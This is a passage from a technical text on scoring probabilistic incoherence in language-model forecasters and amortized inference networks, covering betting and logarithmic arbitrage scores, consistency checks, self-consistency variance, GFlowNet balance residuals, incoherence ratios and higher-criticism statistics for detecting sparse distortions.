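In the last example of the previous section, the routes to a harm totalled 0.010 but the harm itself was put at 0.001, a tenfold understatement. Those answers have a logarithmic score of 0.0047, nearly sixty times the score for two answers near 0.5 that differ by the same 0.009. However, answers of 0.50 and 0.60 for a statement and its negation score 0.010, about twice the score for the harm example. The logarithmic rule gives proportional errors more weight, but a tenfold error about a rare harm can still score lower than a modest error about a statement with a probability near 0.5.

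Asking the same question in more ways can raise the score. Suppose one wording gets 0.005 and another gets 0.05, for a score of 0.024. If eight more wordings also get 0.05, the score rises to 0.059, because the trader can profit from one outlier against nine answers that agree. The trader's best price is the one whose log-odds equal the average of the answers' log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. The total-stake score stays at 0.0225 however many wordings agree.

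### Adding up different laws

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used a separate measure for each kind of consistency check and scaled them all to run from 0 to 1. They had no principled way to tell whether 0.3 on one check was worse than 0.3 on another. Most of the measures were also linear, so the pair of answers 0.50 and 0.60 scored the same as the pair 0.89 and 0.01.

Logarithmic arbitrage measures violations of every law in the same unit, profit against the same market maker. If two linked query sets share no questions, a trader can exploit both, so the sum of the two profits is also a guaranteed profit. The sum of a product-rule residual and a complement residual has no such interpretation.

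The sum is harder to interpret when two laws use the same answer. In the rain example, an error in "rain and wet grass" breaks both the product rule and additivity, so adding their scores counts it twice. The tester can avoid this by scoring all the questions as one set.

### Ten laws and the forecasters of 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, some both with and without written reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these. They used 242 base questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

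GPT-4o combined the base questions into linked query sets, and a second check rejected sets without the intended logical relation. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each of ten laws, one question at a time. The team compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. In the table below, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. The last column gives the share of o1-mini's sets that scored at least 0.01, the study's cut-off for a failure.

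| Law | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions | o1-mini failures, platform / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Equal answers to equivalent questions | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Inclusion | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
| Upper and lower bounds on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
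| Upper and lower bounds on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| Additivity | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Product rule with three statements | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% / 45% |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | not reported |

These correlations rest on at most 15 forecasters, because the team left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. With so few forecasters, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only the correlations for the two product rules and the bounds on "A and B" exceed that on both sets of questions, and the one for the bounds barely does on the news questions. The negative correlations may therefore be noise.

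The product-rule result is stronger. For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The product-rule result may be stronger because the rule is hard to satisfy without a real model of the events. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the complement, equivalence and total-probability tests perfectly, but it scores 0.069 on the product rule, which requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 where the forecaster answered 0.5.

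The team also tried to repair GPT-4o mini's answers by asking it related questions and replacing its original answer with the trader's final price. This reduced violations of the law they used for the repair, and repeating the process reduced them further. It did not reliably reduce violations of other laws or make the forecasts more accurate. So if developers have trained or corrected a network on particular laws, the tester should score it on different ones.

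### Guaranteed accuracy forgone

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by stating the probability they actually hold. The logarithmic and squared penalties are proper, but the absolute error is not. For example, someone who believes an event has probability 0.60 expects an absolute error of 0.48 if they state 0.60 and 0.47 if they state 0.65.

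Predd and colleagues proved that, under any continuous proper rule that adds up penalties across questions, some coherent set of answers beats each incoherent set in every possible outcome. No other answers do at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. In their example, event E can happen only if F does, but a forecaster gives 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F. Compare this with answers of 0.60 and 0.90:

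| Outcome | Squared penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Squared penalty for 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.370 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.170 |

De Finetti had already proved the result for the squared penalty. Later proofs, discussed in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), do not require penalties to add up across questions. In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) show that, for a large class of proper rules, forecasts avoid being dominated exactly when they avoid a sure loss in betting. Under these rules, betting and scoring therefore identify the same answers as incoherent, though they may give different measures of how incoherent those answers are.

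Logarithmic arbitrage can be interpreted in terms of accuracy instead of money. The trader's payoff in each outcome is the amount by which the network's penalty would fall if it switched to the trader's prices. The score is therefore the largest improvement in accuracy that the network could have guaranteed by changing its answers. For example, switching from 0.89 and 0.01 to 0.966 and 0.034 lowers the total logarithmic penalty by 0.057 whether the statement is true or false.

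Every proper rule of this kind has its own version of the score. For the squared penalty, the score is the squared distance from the given answers to the nearest coherent ones. It is 0.005 for the pair 0.50 and 0.60, and also for the pair 0.89 and 0.01, so the extra sensitivity near 0 and 1 comes from the logarithm, not from properness.

*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) finds that, for suitable pairs of incoherence and accuracy measures, reducing incoherence is compatible with increasing accuracy but not equivalent to it. Moving a network's answers toward the nearest coherent ones can guarantee a gain in accuracy. But when two networks are incoherent in different ways, the less incoherent one may still be less accurate in the outcome that occurs.

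### Konek's objection to betting measures

Staffel argues that reducing incoherence in the right way improves accuracy, which is an epistemic benefit, and reduces Dutch-book loss, which is a practical one. Konek accepts accuracy as a measure of epistemic value but denies that the size of a Dutch-book loss measures practical value. Probabilities are useful in practice because they recommend good actions, and a conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster can both be perfectly coherent.

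His strongest example uses the coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone who gives 0.2 to heads and 0.794 to tails is open to a Dutch book, unlike someone who gives 0.5 to each. But in any choice between two options that depend on the coin, the first person's probabilities lead to an expected result at least as good as the second's.

Konek would measure practical value with a proper scoring rule. For each choice between two options, he calculates how far the option chosen using a given probability falls short of the best option in hindsight. Averaging these shortfalls over the choices someone might face gives a proper scoring rule, and the weight on each kind of choice determines which rule it is. The squared penalty gives equal weight to decisions that depend on whether a probability exceeds 1% and decisions that depend on whether it exceeds 50%. The logarithmic penalty gives the 1%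 decisions about 25 times as much weight as the 50% decisions. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic rule for a network whose answers feed a safety filter with a low threshold.

A defender of betting measures can reply that a tester is looking for a defect, and Konek agrees that a Dutch book is a sure sign of one. He objects only to treating the size of the loss as a measure of how well the answers guide action.

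Logarithmic arbitrage is open to the same objection. Konek compares two partial corrections for someone who gives 0.2 to both heads and tails. The first changes both answers to 0.35, and the second changes them to 0.2 and 0.5. Both have a Dutch-book loss of 0.15 per unit of total stake, but the second guides action better, with an expected logarithmic penalty of 1.19 against 1.48 for the first. Logarithmic arbitrage ranks them in the wrong order because it is lower for the first (0.094) than for the second (0.105). Konek's ranking depends on knowing the coin's true chance, and a tester without an answer key has no equivalent information. His argument therefore counts against using any incoherence score to measure a network's usefulness, and gives no general reason to replace a betting score with a logarithmic one.

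His alternative also depends on assumptions he leaves open. The weights should reflect which decisions are likely to come next, so they change with the setting. The average covers only choices between two options that depend on a single statement. He proves that a correction can improve both accuracy and practical value only for one statement and its negation, and only if the two scoring rules are similar enough. The logarithmic rule and another common one, the spherical rule, are not similar enough for answers of 0.9 and 0.2, so no small move toward coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value. A Dutch-book loss requires none of these assumptions, although the tester still has to choose a cap.

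## Comparing the distribution a network implies with the one it states

The Dutch-book loss and logarithmic arbitrage measure incoherence in answers to yes-or-no questions. Many amortized inference networks instead return a whole distribution, such as a probability for every cell of a table or a density over a model's parameters. The output layer usually forces these probabilities to sum to 1, so a single answer can't break the complement law, but two answers can still conflict. To measure the conflict, the tester can build a distribution from some of the network's answers and compute how far it is from the one the network states directly.

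### Building the implied joint

A joint distribution gives a probability for every combination of values. By repeated use of the product rule, a tester can build one from a marginal (the distribution of one variable on its own) and conditionals for the other variables:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b given a) × P(c given a and b)

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.10 for snow, 0.50 for a late train given snow, and 0.20 for a late train given no snow. Multiplying these probabilities and their complements gives the implied joint distribution. The tester then asks the network for all four joint probabilities in a single query.

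| | Snow, late | Snow, on time | No snow, late | No snow, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Queried | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Log-ratio residual | −0.92 | +0.47 | 0 | 0 |

In the queried joint, the train is late 20% of the time whether or not it snows.

The result of the comparison can depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose the network also gives a probability of 0.20 for a late train, and 0.10 for snow whether the train is late or on time. Starting from the train instead of the weather then reproduces the queried joint exactly, and the tester finds no discrepancy. A coherent network would imply the same joint in every order, so it is worth building the joint in more than one order.

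### What each distance registers

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding cells, which is 0.03 here. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event, which in this case is "snow and a late train".

Summed over the four cells, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(implied‖queried) is 0.022 and D(queried‖implied) is 0.019. Both divergences weight each cell's log-ratio by the cell's probability. The largest unweighted log-ratio residual is 0.92 in absolute value, for "snow and late", whose implied probability is 2.5 times the queried one.

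Two variations on the example show how the measures differ. In the first, the network moves 0.03 of probability from "no snow, on time" to "no snow, late" and leaves the snow cells unchanged. The second keeps the original distortion but makes snow a hundred times rarer.

| Case | Total variation | D(implied‖queried) | D(queried‖implied) | Largest log-ratio residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.03 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.92 |
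| Shift between common cells | 0.03 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 | 0.15 |
| Snow a hundred times rarer | 0.0003 | 0.00022 | 0.00019 | 0.92 |

Total variation can't distinguish a shift in a rare cell from an equal shift in a common one. The divergences can, but they shrink in proportion when the whole affected region becomes rarer. Only the largest log-ratio residual stays the same. It can also be large for harmless errors, since a network that returns 0.000003 instead of 0.000001 has a residual of 1.1. Testers who use it probably need to exclude cells below some minimum probability. They should apply that minimum to the implied joint, so that a cell isn't excluded just because the network understates its probability.

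The direction of the divergence matters most when the network assigns a cell almost no probability. If it put "snow and late" at 0.0001 and "snow and on time" at 0.0999, D(implied‖queried) would rise to 0.28, but D(queried‖implied) would rise only to 0.069. D(queried‖implied) could never exceed 0.07, however far the network lowered "snow and late". A tester who worries about understated events should therefore put the implied distribution first.

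### Where the test points come from

A table of 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million cells, so the tester usually has to compare a sample of them. The average squared log-ratio residual then depends on how the tester draws the sample, even if the network's answers stay the same.

| Source of the test points | Share of draws that land on "snow and late" | Average squared log-ratio residual |
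|---|---|---|
| Queried joint | 2% | 0.034 |
| Implied joint | 5% | 0.053 |
| All four cells equally | 25% | 0.265 |
| The two snow cells equally | 50% | 0.530 |

The scores differ by a factor of 15. The queried joint is the worst distribution to sample from when looking for an understated event, because the understatement makes the event rarer in the sample. If snow is a hundred times rarer, 1,000 draws from the queried joint have an 82% chance of missing the distorted cell.

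Researchers who train amortized networks already calculate residuals of this kind as penalties to minimize. A tester can use them as measurements, but has to reconsider where to sample the points used to calculate them.

### Self-consistency variance

Some amortized networks take data x and return a density over the parameters θ of a scientific model. Bayes' rule provides a way to check this density. The prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals the overall probability of the data, which doesn't depend on θ. With the network's density as the posterior, the calculation should therefore give the same result for every value of θ.

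Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, turned this into a training penalty. They calculate the logarithm of the ratio at several parameter values and take the variance:

Var over θ of [ln p(θ) + ln p(x given θ) − ln q(θ given x)]

Here q is the network's posterior. The calculation requires neither the true parameters nor the overall probability of the data.

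In the train example, θ is the weather and x is a late train. The prior times the likelihood is 0.05 for snow and 0.18 for no snow. If a network gives snow a probability of 0.10 given a late train, the implied probability of a late train is 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 when calculated with snow and 0.18/0.90 = 0.20 when calculated with no snow. The correct value is 0.23. The logarithms of 0.50 and 0.20 differ by 0.92.

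The variance is 0.076 if the tester draws snow 10% of the time and 0.21 if they draw it half the time. Schmitt and colleagues prove that zero variance under any sampling distribution with the same support as the posterior means zero variance under the true posterior. They make no such claim about nonzero variance, and they warn that a sampling distribution much wider than the true posterior can make the estimate unreliable. They therefore draw parameter values from the network's posterior. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, and they expect the largest contributions to come from regions where that posterior's density is high.

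Drawing parameter values from the network's own posterior may suit training, but it can make a test miss errors. Suppose the network's probability of snow given a late train falls from 0.10 to 0.001. The calculation with snow now gives a "probability" of 50 that trains are late, and the gap between the logarithms grows from 0.92 to 5.6. Yet the variance under the network's own posterior falls from 0.076 to 0.032, because the tester draws snow only about once in a thousand times. Under the prior, the variance rises to about 2.8. A tester looking for parameter values whose probability the network understates should also draw from the prior, even though the estimate is noisier.

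This check is stronger than an ordinary incoherence test if the tester knows the likelihood exactly. Mishra and colleagues prove that the variance is then zero only if the network's posterior is exact, so a network that is coherent but wrong can't pass. This works because the prior and likelihood come from the model rather than the network, which gives the test a partial reference for the correct answer. The guarantee no longer holds if a network has learned the likelihood too. For example, the variance is also zero for a network that ignores the data and returns the prior as its posterior and the same likelihood for every parameter value.

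In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues trained a network to estimate the ten-dimensional mean of a normal distribution, using simulations with a prior centred on zero. For observations centred on 2 or higher, the standard network's posterior collapsed to almost zero width. Adding the self-consistency penalty on 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 made the posterior nearly exact, even for observations farther out. Large violations outside the training data may therefore be ordinary approximation error.

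*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies the same penalty to unlabelled real data, averaged over the observations. Testers should evaluate a network trained this way on different observations, because a low variance on the training observations may not extend to others.

The ratio also gives an implied value for the probability of the data, which some networks estimate directly. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found, in two synthetic and two real case studies, that methods that calculated this probability through the posterior consistently outperformed methods that estimated it directly. So when the two values conflict, the direct estimate is perhaps more likely to be wrong.

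### Balance violations in generative flow networks

A generative flow network builds an object, such as a molecule or an explanation, step by step. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive score called the reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior. The name comes from treating probability as water that runs from a starting state, through partly built objects, to finished ones. The flow into each partly built object should equal the flow out of it.

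*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes each of the three standard training losses as an average of the squared log ratio of a forward flow to a backward flow. The losses differ in where they compare the two flows.

| Residual | Forward flow | Backward flow | Compared at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Total flow into a state | Total flow out of it, or its reward if it is a finished object | Each state |
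| Detailed balance | F(s) × P(s′ given s) | F(s′) × P(s given s′) | Each step |
| Trajectory balance | Total flow × all forward step probabilities | Reward × all backward step probabilities | Each complete path |

F(s) is the network's estimate of the flow through state s, and the reward replaces F(s′) when s′ is a finished object. Detailed balance is the product rule in another form, because each side is a way of calculating the flow along the same step.

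The detailed-balance residuals along a path add up to its trajectory residual, since the flows through the intermediate states cancel. If each of ten steps has a residual of −0.09, the path has a residual of −0.9, and the squared residual is 0.0081 for each step but 0.81 for the path. Checking whole paths is therefore better for detecting a distortion that builds up over many small steps. But errors of opposite sign can cancel along a path, and checking single steps is more useful for locating the fault.

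These residuals also depend heavily on which steps or paths the tester samples. *Trajectory balance* (2022), which introduced the path version, restates an earlier guarantee that perfectly minimizing the average detailed balance loss produces a correct sampler, provided that training has some chance of drawing every step. In practice, according to *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026), training generally draws paths from a sampler that depends on the network's current behaviour. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example with a target distribution made of rings, in which a common exploration method can keep drawing from a region that the network already approximates well while the network misrepresents other regions of high probability. Hu and colleagues likewise find that a small average residual is informative only if the sample covers where the forward and backward flows disagree.

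A tester can also search for violations. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) trains a second network, the teacher, with a reward based partly on the first network's trajectory residuals. The first network then trains on paths from the teacher as well as its own. A tester could train a similar teacher against a finished network. The largest residual from such a search will exceed the largest from a random sample of similar size, so the two methods need different thresholds.

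### Weighting answers by confidence

A tester may trust some answers more than others. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, provides a way to include this in the score. A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of marginal and conditional distributions, which may conflict, each with a confidence weight β. To score the graph, the tester considers every possible joint distribution μ and calculates its total disagreement with the collection:

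Σ β × [average over x drawn from μ of D(μ(Y given x) ‖ p(Y given x))]

The sum runs over the distributions p in the graph. An unconditional distribution has no x to average over, so its term is β times an ordinary divergence. The inconsistency of the graph is the smallest value of this sum over all μ.

If the graph contains just two distributions over the same variable, p with confidence r and q with confidence s, the inconsistency is

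−(r + s) ln Σ [p(x)^r × q(x)^s]^(1/(r + s))

The implied and queried joints from the train example score 0.0103 when both confidences are 1. For a yes-or-no question, the score at this setting has the same formula as the logarithmic arbitrage between two wordings. As the tester's confidence in the implied joint increases without limit, the score approaches D(implied‖queried), or 0.022. If confidence in the queried joint increases without limit instead, the score approaches D(queried‖implied), or 0.019. A tester who uses the divergence in one direction is therefore trusting one of the two sets of answers completely.

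Richardson treats the weights as the modeller's own judgment. A tester could reasonably give more weight to answers that stay stable across repeated queries. Adding a distribution or increasing a weight never lowers the inconsistency, so scores are comparable only between graphs with the same structure and weights.

Minimizing over μ can hide contradictions. Suppose the network gives a late train a probability of 0.50 given snow under one wording and 0.20 under another, but its answers for no snow agree. If the graph contains only these conditionals, its inconsistency is zero, because a μ in which it never snows agrees with all of them. Adding the network's 0.10 probability of snow, with unlimited confidence, raises the inconsistency to 0.0105. Fixing that probability at 0.50 instead raises it to 0.053. A tester concerned about a rare condition can therefore fix its probability at a high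 value, which has the same effect as drawing more test points there.

One of Richardson's results is an extreme case of the same problem. If two deterministic rules disagree on some inputs, the inconsistency is the confidence in the input distribution times −ln of the share of inputs on which the rules agree. It doesn't depend on confidence in the rules themselves. If the rules contradict each other on 1% of inputs and confidence in the input distribution is 1, the inconsistency is only 0.01.

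The inconsistency is also hard to compute for large graphs. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even approximating it closely is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. A standard solver is enough for tables of a few variables.

### Predictions before and after an update

The comparisons so far use answers based on the same evidence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's current prediction for a target with its predictions after receiving new data. The tester draws a block of observations from the model's prediction of the next data, updates the model on that block, and has it predict the target again. The model's prediction for the block and its later predictions for the target together define the update-induced joint. The joint's marginal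 for the target is the average of the later predictions over blocks drawn this way. The model is coherent for this target and update if that average equals its current prediction.

Suppose a network currently assigns probability 0.20 to a late train and 0.10 to snow. After updating on snow, it assigns 0.50 to a late train, and after updating on no snow, it assigns 0.20. The average later prediction is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.23, so the total variation distance between it and the current prediction is 0.03.

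A bettor can turn this gap into a certain profit with three trades:

1. Before the weather is known, sell the network a ticket that pays 1 if the train is on time, at its current price of 0.80.
2. Also buy from the network, for 0.77, a contract that will pay whatever price the network puts on that ticket once it has seen the weather.
3. After the update, use the payment from the contract to buy the same kind of ticket from the network.

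The payouts on the two tickets cancel, so the network loses 0.03 whatever happens. Reason and colleagues limit the size of the trades by requiring the network's wealth to cover the largest possible payment on everything it has sold. Under this limit, a bettor can be certain of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the network's wealth, where D is the total variation. This share can never exceed one-half, and here it is 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029.

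### The incoherence ratio

The tester usually has to estimate the average later prediction from a limited number of updates. Even a perfectly coherent model would show some total variation in such a sample by chance. Reason and colleagues therefore use a kernel distance. A kernel converts each outcome into a set of features, and the distance compares the average features under the two distributions. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator, although the estimate can be negative when the true value is near zero.

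A kernel distance can miss any difference that its features don't capture. If the features are only a number and its square, for example, they can't distinguish a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability from one that is 0 with probability 0.75 and +2 or −2 with probability 0.125 each. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the kernel distance between them is zero, but they never take the same value, so their total variation distance is 1. For classification, Reason and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each class its own feature. For continuous targets, they use 256 randomly chosen waves, which can't detect every difference. A small kernel distance on a continuous target therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the sure loss.

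The size of the shift also depends on how much a model moves when it updates. To compare models that move by different amounts, Reason and colleagues define the incoherence ratio:

Ψ = squared distance from the current prediction to the average later prediction ÷ average squared distance of individual later predictions from their average

In the train example, the systematic shift is 0.03 and its square is 0.0009. The later predictions have a mean of 0.23 and a variance of 0.0081, so the ratio of the squared shift to the variance is 0.11, compared with zero for a coherent model.

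Random noise in the update lowers the ratio. If each update also added or subtracted 0.10 at random, the variance would rise to 0.0181 and the ratio would fall to 0.05, but the systematic shift and the sure loss would not change. The tester can correct for this by updating twice on each block, which separates the noise from the model's response to the data.

The ratio is also weak at detecting targeted distortions because the blocks are drawn from the model's own predictions. If the network assigned snow a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the average later prediction would be 0.203 and the ratio would be only 0.01. Reason and colleagues chose not to draw blocks from real data because that would mix inconsistency with inaccuracy. A tester who suspects that a network understates an event's probability should also update the network on that event directly.

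### Sparse Gaussian processes and TabPFN

Reason and colleagues first tried the ratio where they could calculate the exact answer. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function and gives the uncertainty of its prediction at each point. A sparse Gaussian process approximates this by summarizing the data with a limited number of inducing points, and adding points makes it more exact. In 200 tasks, each model received 24 observations and then updated on 8 more. One version of the sparse process kept its inducing points fixed during the update, while another reselected them. They also tested the incTNP, an amortized network trained on functions from the same Gaussian process.

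| Model | Inducing points | Incoherence ratio | Error before update | Error after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse, fixed points | 10 | 0.124 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Sparse, fixed points | 16 | 0.040 | 0.0045 | 0.070 |
| Sparse, fixed points | 24 | 0.012 | below 0.0001 | 0.0053 |
| Sparse, points selected again | 10 | 1.16 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Sparse, points selected again | 16 | 0.153 | 0.0045 | 0.029 |
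| Sparse, points selected again | 24 | 0.000005 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| incTNP | none | 0.013 | 0.0031 | 0.0029 |

The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact prediction. Within each version, better approximations had lower ratios, as they should for a useful measure. Between versions, the ratio did not predict accuracy. With 16 points, selecting them again gave nearly four times the ratio of keeping them fixed, but less than half the error after the update. The incTNP and the sparse process with 24 fixed points had almost the same ratio, but the incTNP was far less accurate before the update and more accurate after it.

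The second experiment used three regression and five classification data sets. TabPFN, the amortized network in this comparison, takes in a whole table of examples and predicts new rows in one pass. Reason and colleagues ran it with and without its standard preprocessing, which adjusts to the data at each update.

| Model | Median ratio, regression | Median ratio, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian models | 0.000 | 0.000 |
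| Full Laplace approximation | not tested | 0.004 |
| TabPFN without preprocessing | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN with preprocessing | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.470 | 0.883 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.900 | 0.273 |

One version or another of TabPFN was the most accurate model on seven of the eight data sets. But on every classification data set, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, an older method that replaces the exact posterior with a bell curve. On a data set of German credit records, preprocessing raised TabPFN's ratio from 0.071 to 0.425 while barely changing its accuracy. Testers should therefore measure the complete system, not just the network inside it. Updating TabPFN takes a lot of computation, so its results rest on one random split of each data set and 128 updates, compared with ten splits and 500 updates for the other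 models.

The order of the models was similar across data sets, but the ratio's values varied. Kernel ridge regression scored 0.008 on one data set and 0.12 on another. Halving or doubling the kernel width changed the order only for pairs of models that were already close. The ratio can therefore rank models on one problem, but a threshold from one problem shouldn't carry over to another.

BART, a Bayesian method that averages many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71 in regression. Most of this came from its random sampler. When Reason and colleagues reran the sampler on the original data with no new observations, the squared shift was as large as after a real update, or slightly larger. Noise in the updates lowers the ratio by increasing the spread, but noise in the current prediction can raise it by moving that prediction away from the average of later ones, which looks like a systematic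 shift. Rerunning a randomized system without new data takes little compute and can check for this.

Besides the ratio, Reason and colleagues provide a test of exact coherence that stays valid whenever the tester stops it, and a separate measure called action coherence, which assesses whether incoherence changes a decision. They pool the ratio over many evaluation points by dividing the sum of the squared shifts by the sum of the spreads. If 63 of 64 points had a ratio of 0.01, one had a ratio of 1, and all had the same spread, the pooled ratio would be 0.025. A sparse Gaussian process with 18 fixed points had about the same ratio because of ordinary approximation error.

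## Combining scores over many query sets: what averages hide

One bad evaluation point among 64 barely raised the pooled incoherence ratio. Other scores have the same problem, because a tester who runs thousands of linked query sets has to reduce the residuals to a few numbers. Whether a distortion shows up in those numbers depends on how many sets it affects, how far it shifts their residuals, and how the tester combines the residuals.

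Suppose a tester runs 10,000 query sets with one residual each. The residuals are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 from approximation error and sampling noise combined. A narrow distortion adds 0.15 to the residuals of 10 sets, and a broad one adds 0.01 to the residuals of 1,000 sets.

### Six summaries of the same residuals

The table gives the typical value of each summary. The number in brackets is the distance from the value for noise alone, in standard errors.

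| Summary | Noise alone | Narrow distortion | Broad distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.00015 (0.75) | 0.00100 (5.0) |
| Mean size, ignoring sign | 0.01596 | 0.01609 (1.1) | 0.01615 (1.6) |
| Mean square | 0.000400 | 0.000423 (4.0) | 0.000410 (1.8) |
| 99th percentile | 0.0465 | 0.0473 (1.0) | 0.0482 (2.2) |
| Number of sets above 0.05 | 62 | 72 (1.3) | 79 (2.1) |
| Maximum | 0.076 | 0.18 | 0.079 |

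The signed mean has a standard error of 0.02 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.0002. The narrow distortion moves the mean by less than one standard error, so a tester who looks only at the mean misses it. The broad distortion moves the mean by five standard errors, although no single set looks unusual.

The maximum gives the opposite result. With noise alone, the largest residual exceeds 0.088 in about one test in twenty, so 0.088 is a reasonable cut-off. Under the narrow distortion, nearly all of the ten shifted sets have residuals above it. Under the broad distortion, the maximum exceeds it in only 9% of tests, hardly more often than with noise alone.

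The mean square is a possible compromise because squaring gives large residuals more weight, but it depends on knowing the noise accurately. The narrow distortion raises the mean square by about 6%, which is four standard errors if the tester knows the noise exactly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0206 instead of 0.0200 would cause the same rise with no distortion.

These results also apply to the scores from earlier sections. For a statement and its negation, the Dutch-book loss is half the size of the residual when the total stake is capped, so averaging the loss is equivalent to averaging the residual's size. Logarithmic arbitrage is close to the squared residual when the answers are near 0.5, so its average behaves like the mean square. In long identities, the dilution within each set adds to any dilution from averaging across sets.

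A high percentile detects a distortion only if the distortion affects more sets than lie above that percentile. About 100 sets lie above the 99th percentile, so ten distorted sets barely move it. Only five lie above the 99.95th percentile, so the narrow distortion raises it from 0.066 to about 0.15, an increase of more than 30 standard errors. The broad distortion raises it only to 0.068.

The share of sets above a cut-off has a similar weakness. A distortion confined to one set in a thousand could raise a failure rate like those in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by at most 0.1 percentage points. A share also counts sets just above the cut-off and sets far above it equally.

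### Sparse and dense distortions

The cut-off matters a great deal. The next table shows how many sets exceed each of three cut-offs, and adds an intermediate distortion that shifts 100 sets by 0.04. The number in brackets is again the excess over noise alone, now in standard deviations of the count.

| Cut-off | Noise alone | 10 sets shifted by 0.15 | 100 sets shifted by 0.04 | 1,000 sets shifted by 0.01 |
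|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,587 | 1,595 (0.2) | 1,655 (1.9) | 1,736 (4.1) |
| 0.05 | 62 | 72 (1.3) | 92 (3.8) | 79 (2.1) |
| 0.08 | 0.3 | 10.3 (18) | 2.6 (4.0) | 0.5 (0.4) |

A tester who doesn't know how many sets are affected can't choose the best cut-off in advance. Higher criticism solves this by trying all of them. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring the excess in standard deviations:

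HC(α) = √n × (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √[α(1 − α)]

Here n is the number of tests. A residual is significant at level α if noise alone would produce one at least that large with probability at most α. The psychologist's score is −0.43. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, took the largest value of HC(α) over all levels up to some maximum, usually one-half. Each cut-off in the table corresponds to one level, and the number in brackets is the expected value of HC(α) at that level.

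Taking the maximum over many levels also increases the score that noise alone can reach. Donoho and Jin (2014) simulated this for 10,000 tests in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. The 5% critical value was about 3.2 for a trimmed version of the statistic, which skips any cut-off that noise alone would exceed less than once on average. Without trimming, the smallest p-value can dominate, and the critical value rises to about 4.7. At the 1% level, the critical value is about 4 with trimming and 10 without.

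The trimmed statistic would typically be around 8 for the narrow distortion and at least 4 for the other two, so this one test usually detects each of them. The advantage is clearest for the intermediate distortion, which moves the signed mean by only two standard errors and pushes the maximum past 0.088 in only 57% of tests. Donoho and Jin simulated a larger version of this case, in which 1,000 of a million tests were shifted by two standard deviations. Over 100 repetitions, the scores with and without the shift were well separated.

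Trimming makes targeted distortions harder to detect. If only one set were shifted by 0.15, the trimmed score would usually stay below 3.2, because one extra set adds only about one standard deviation at the strictest cut-off trimming allows. The maximum would almost certainly detect that set, so both scores are worth reporting.

### How small a distortion anyone can detect

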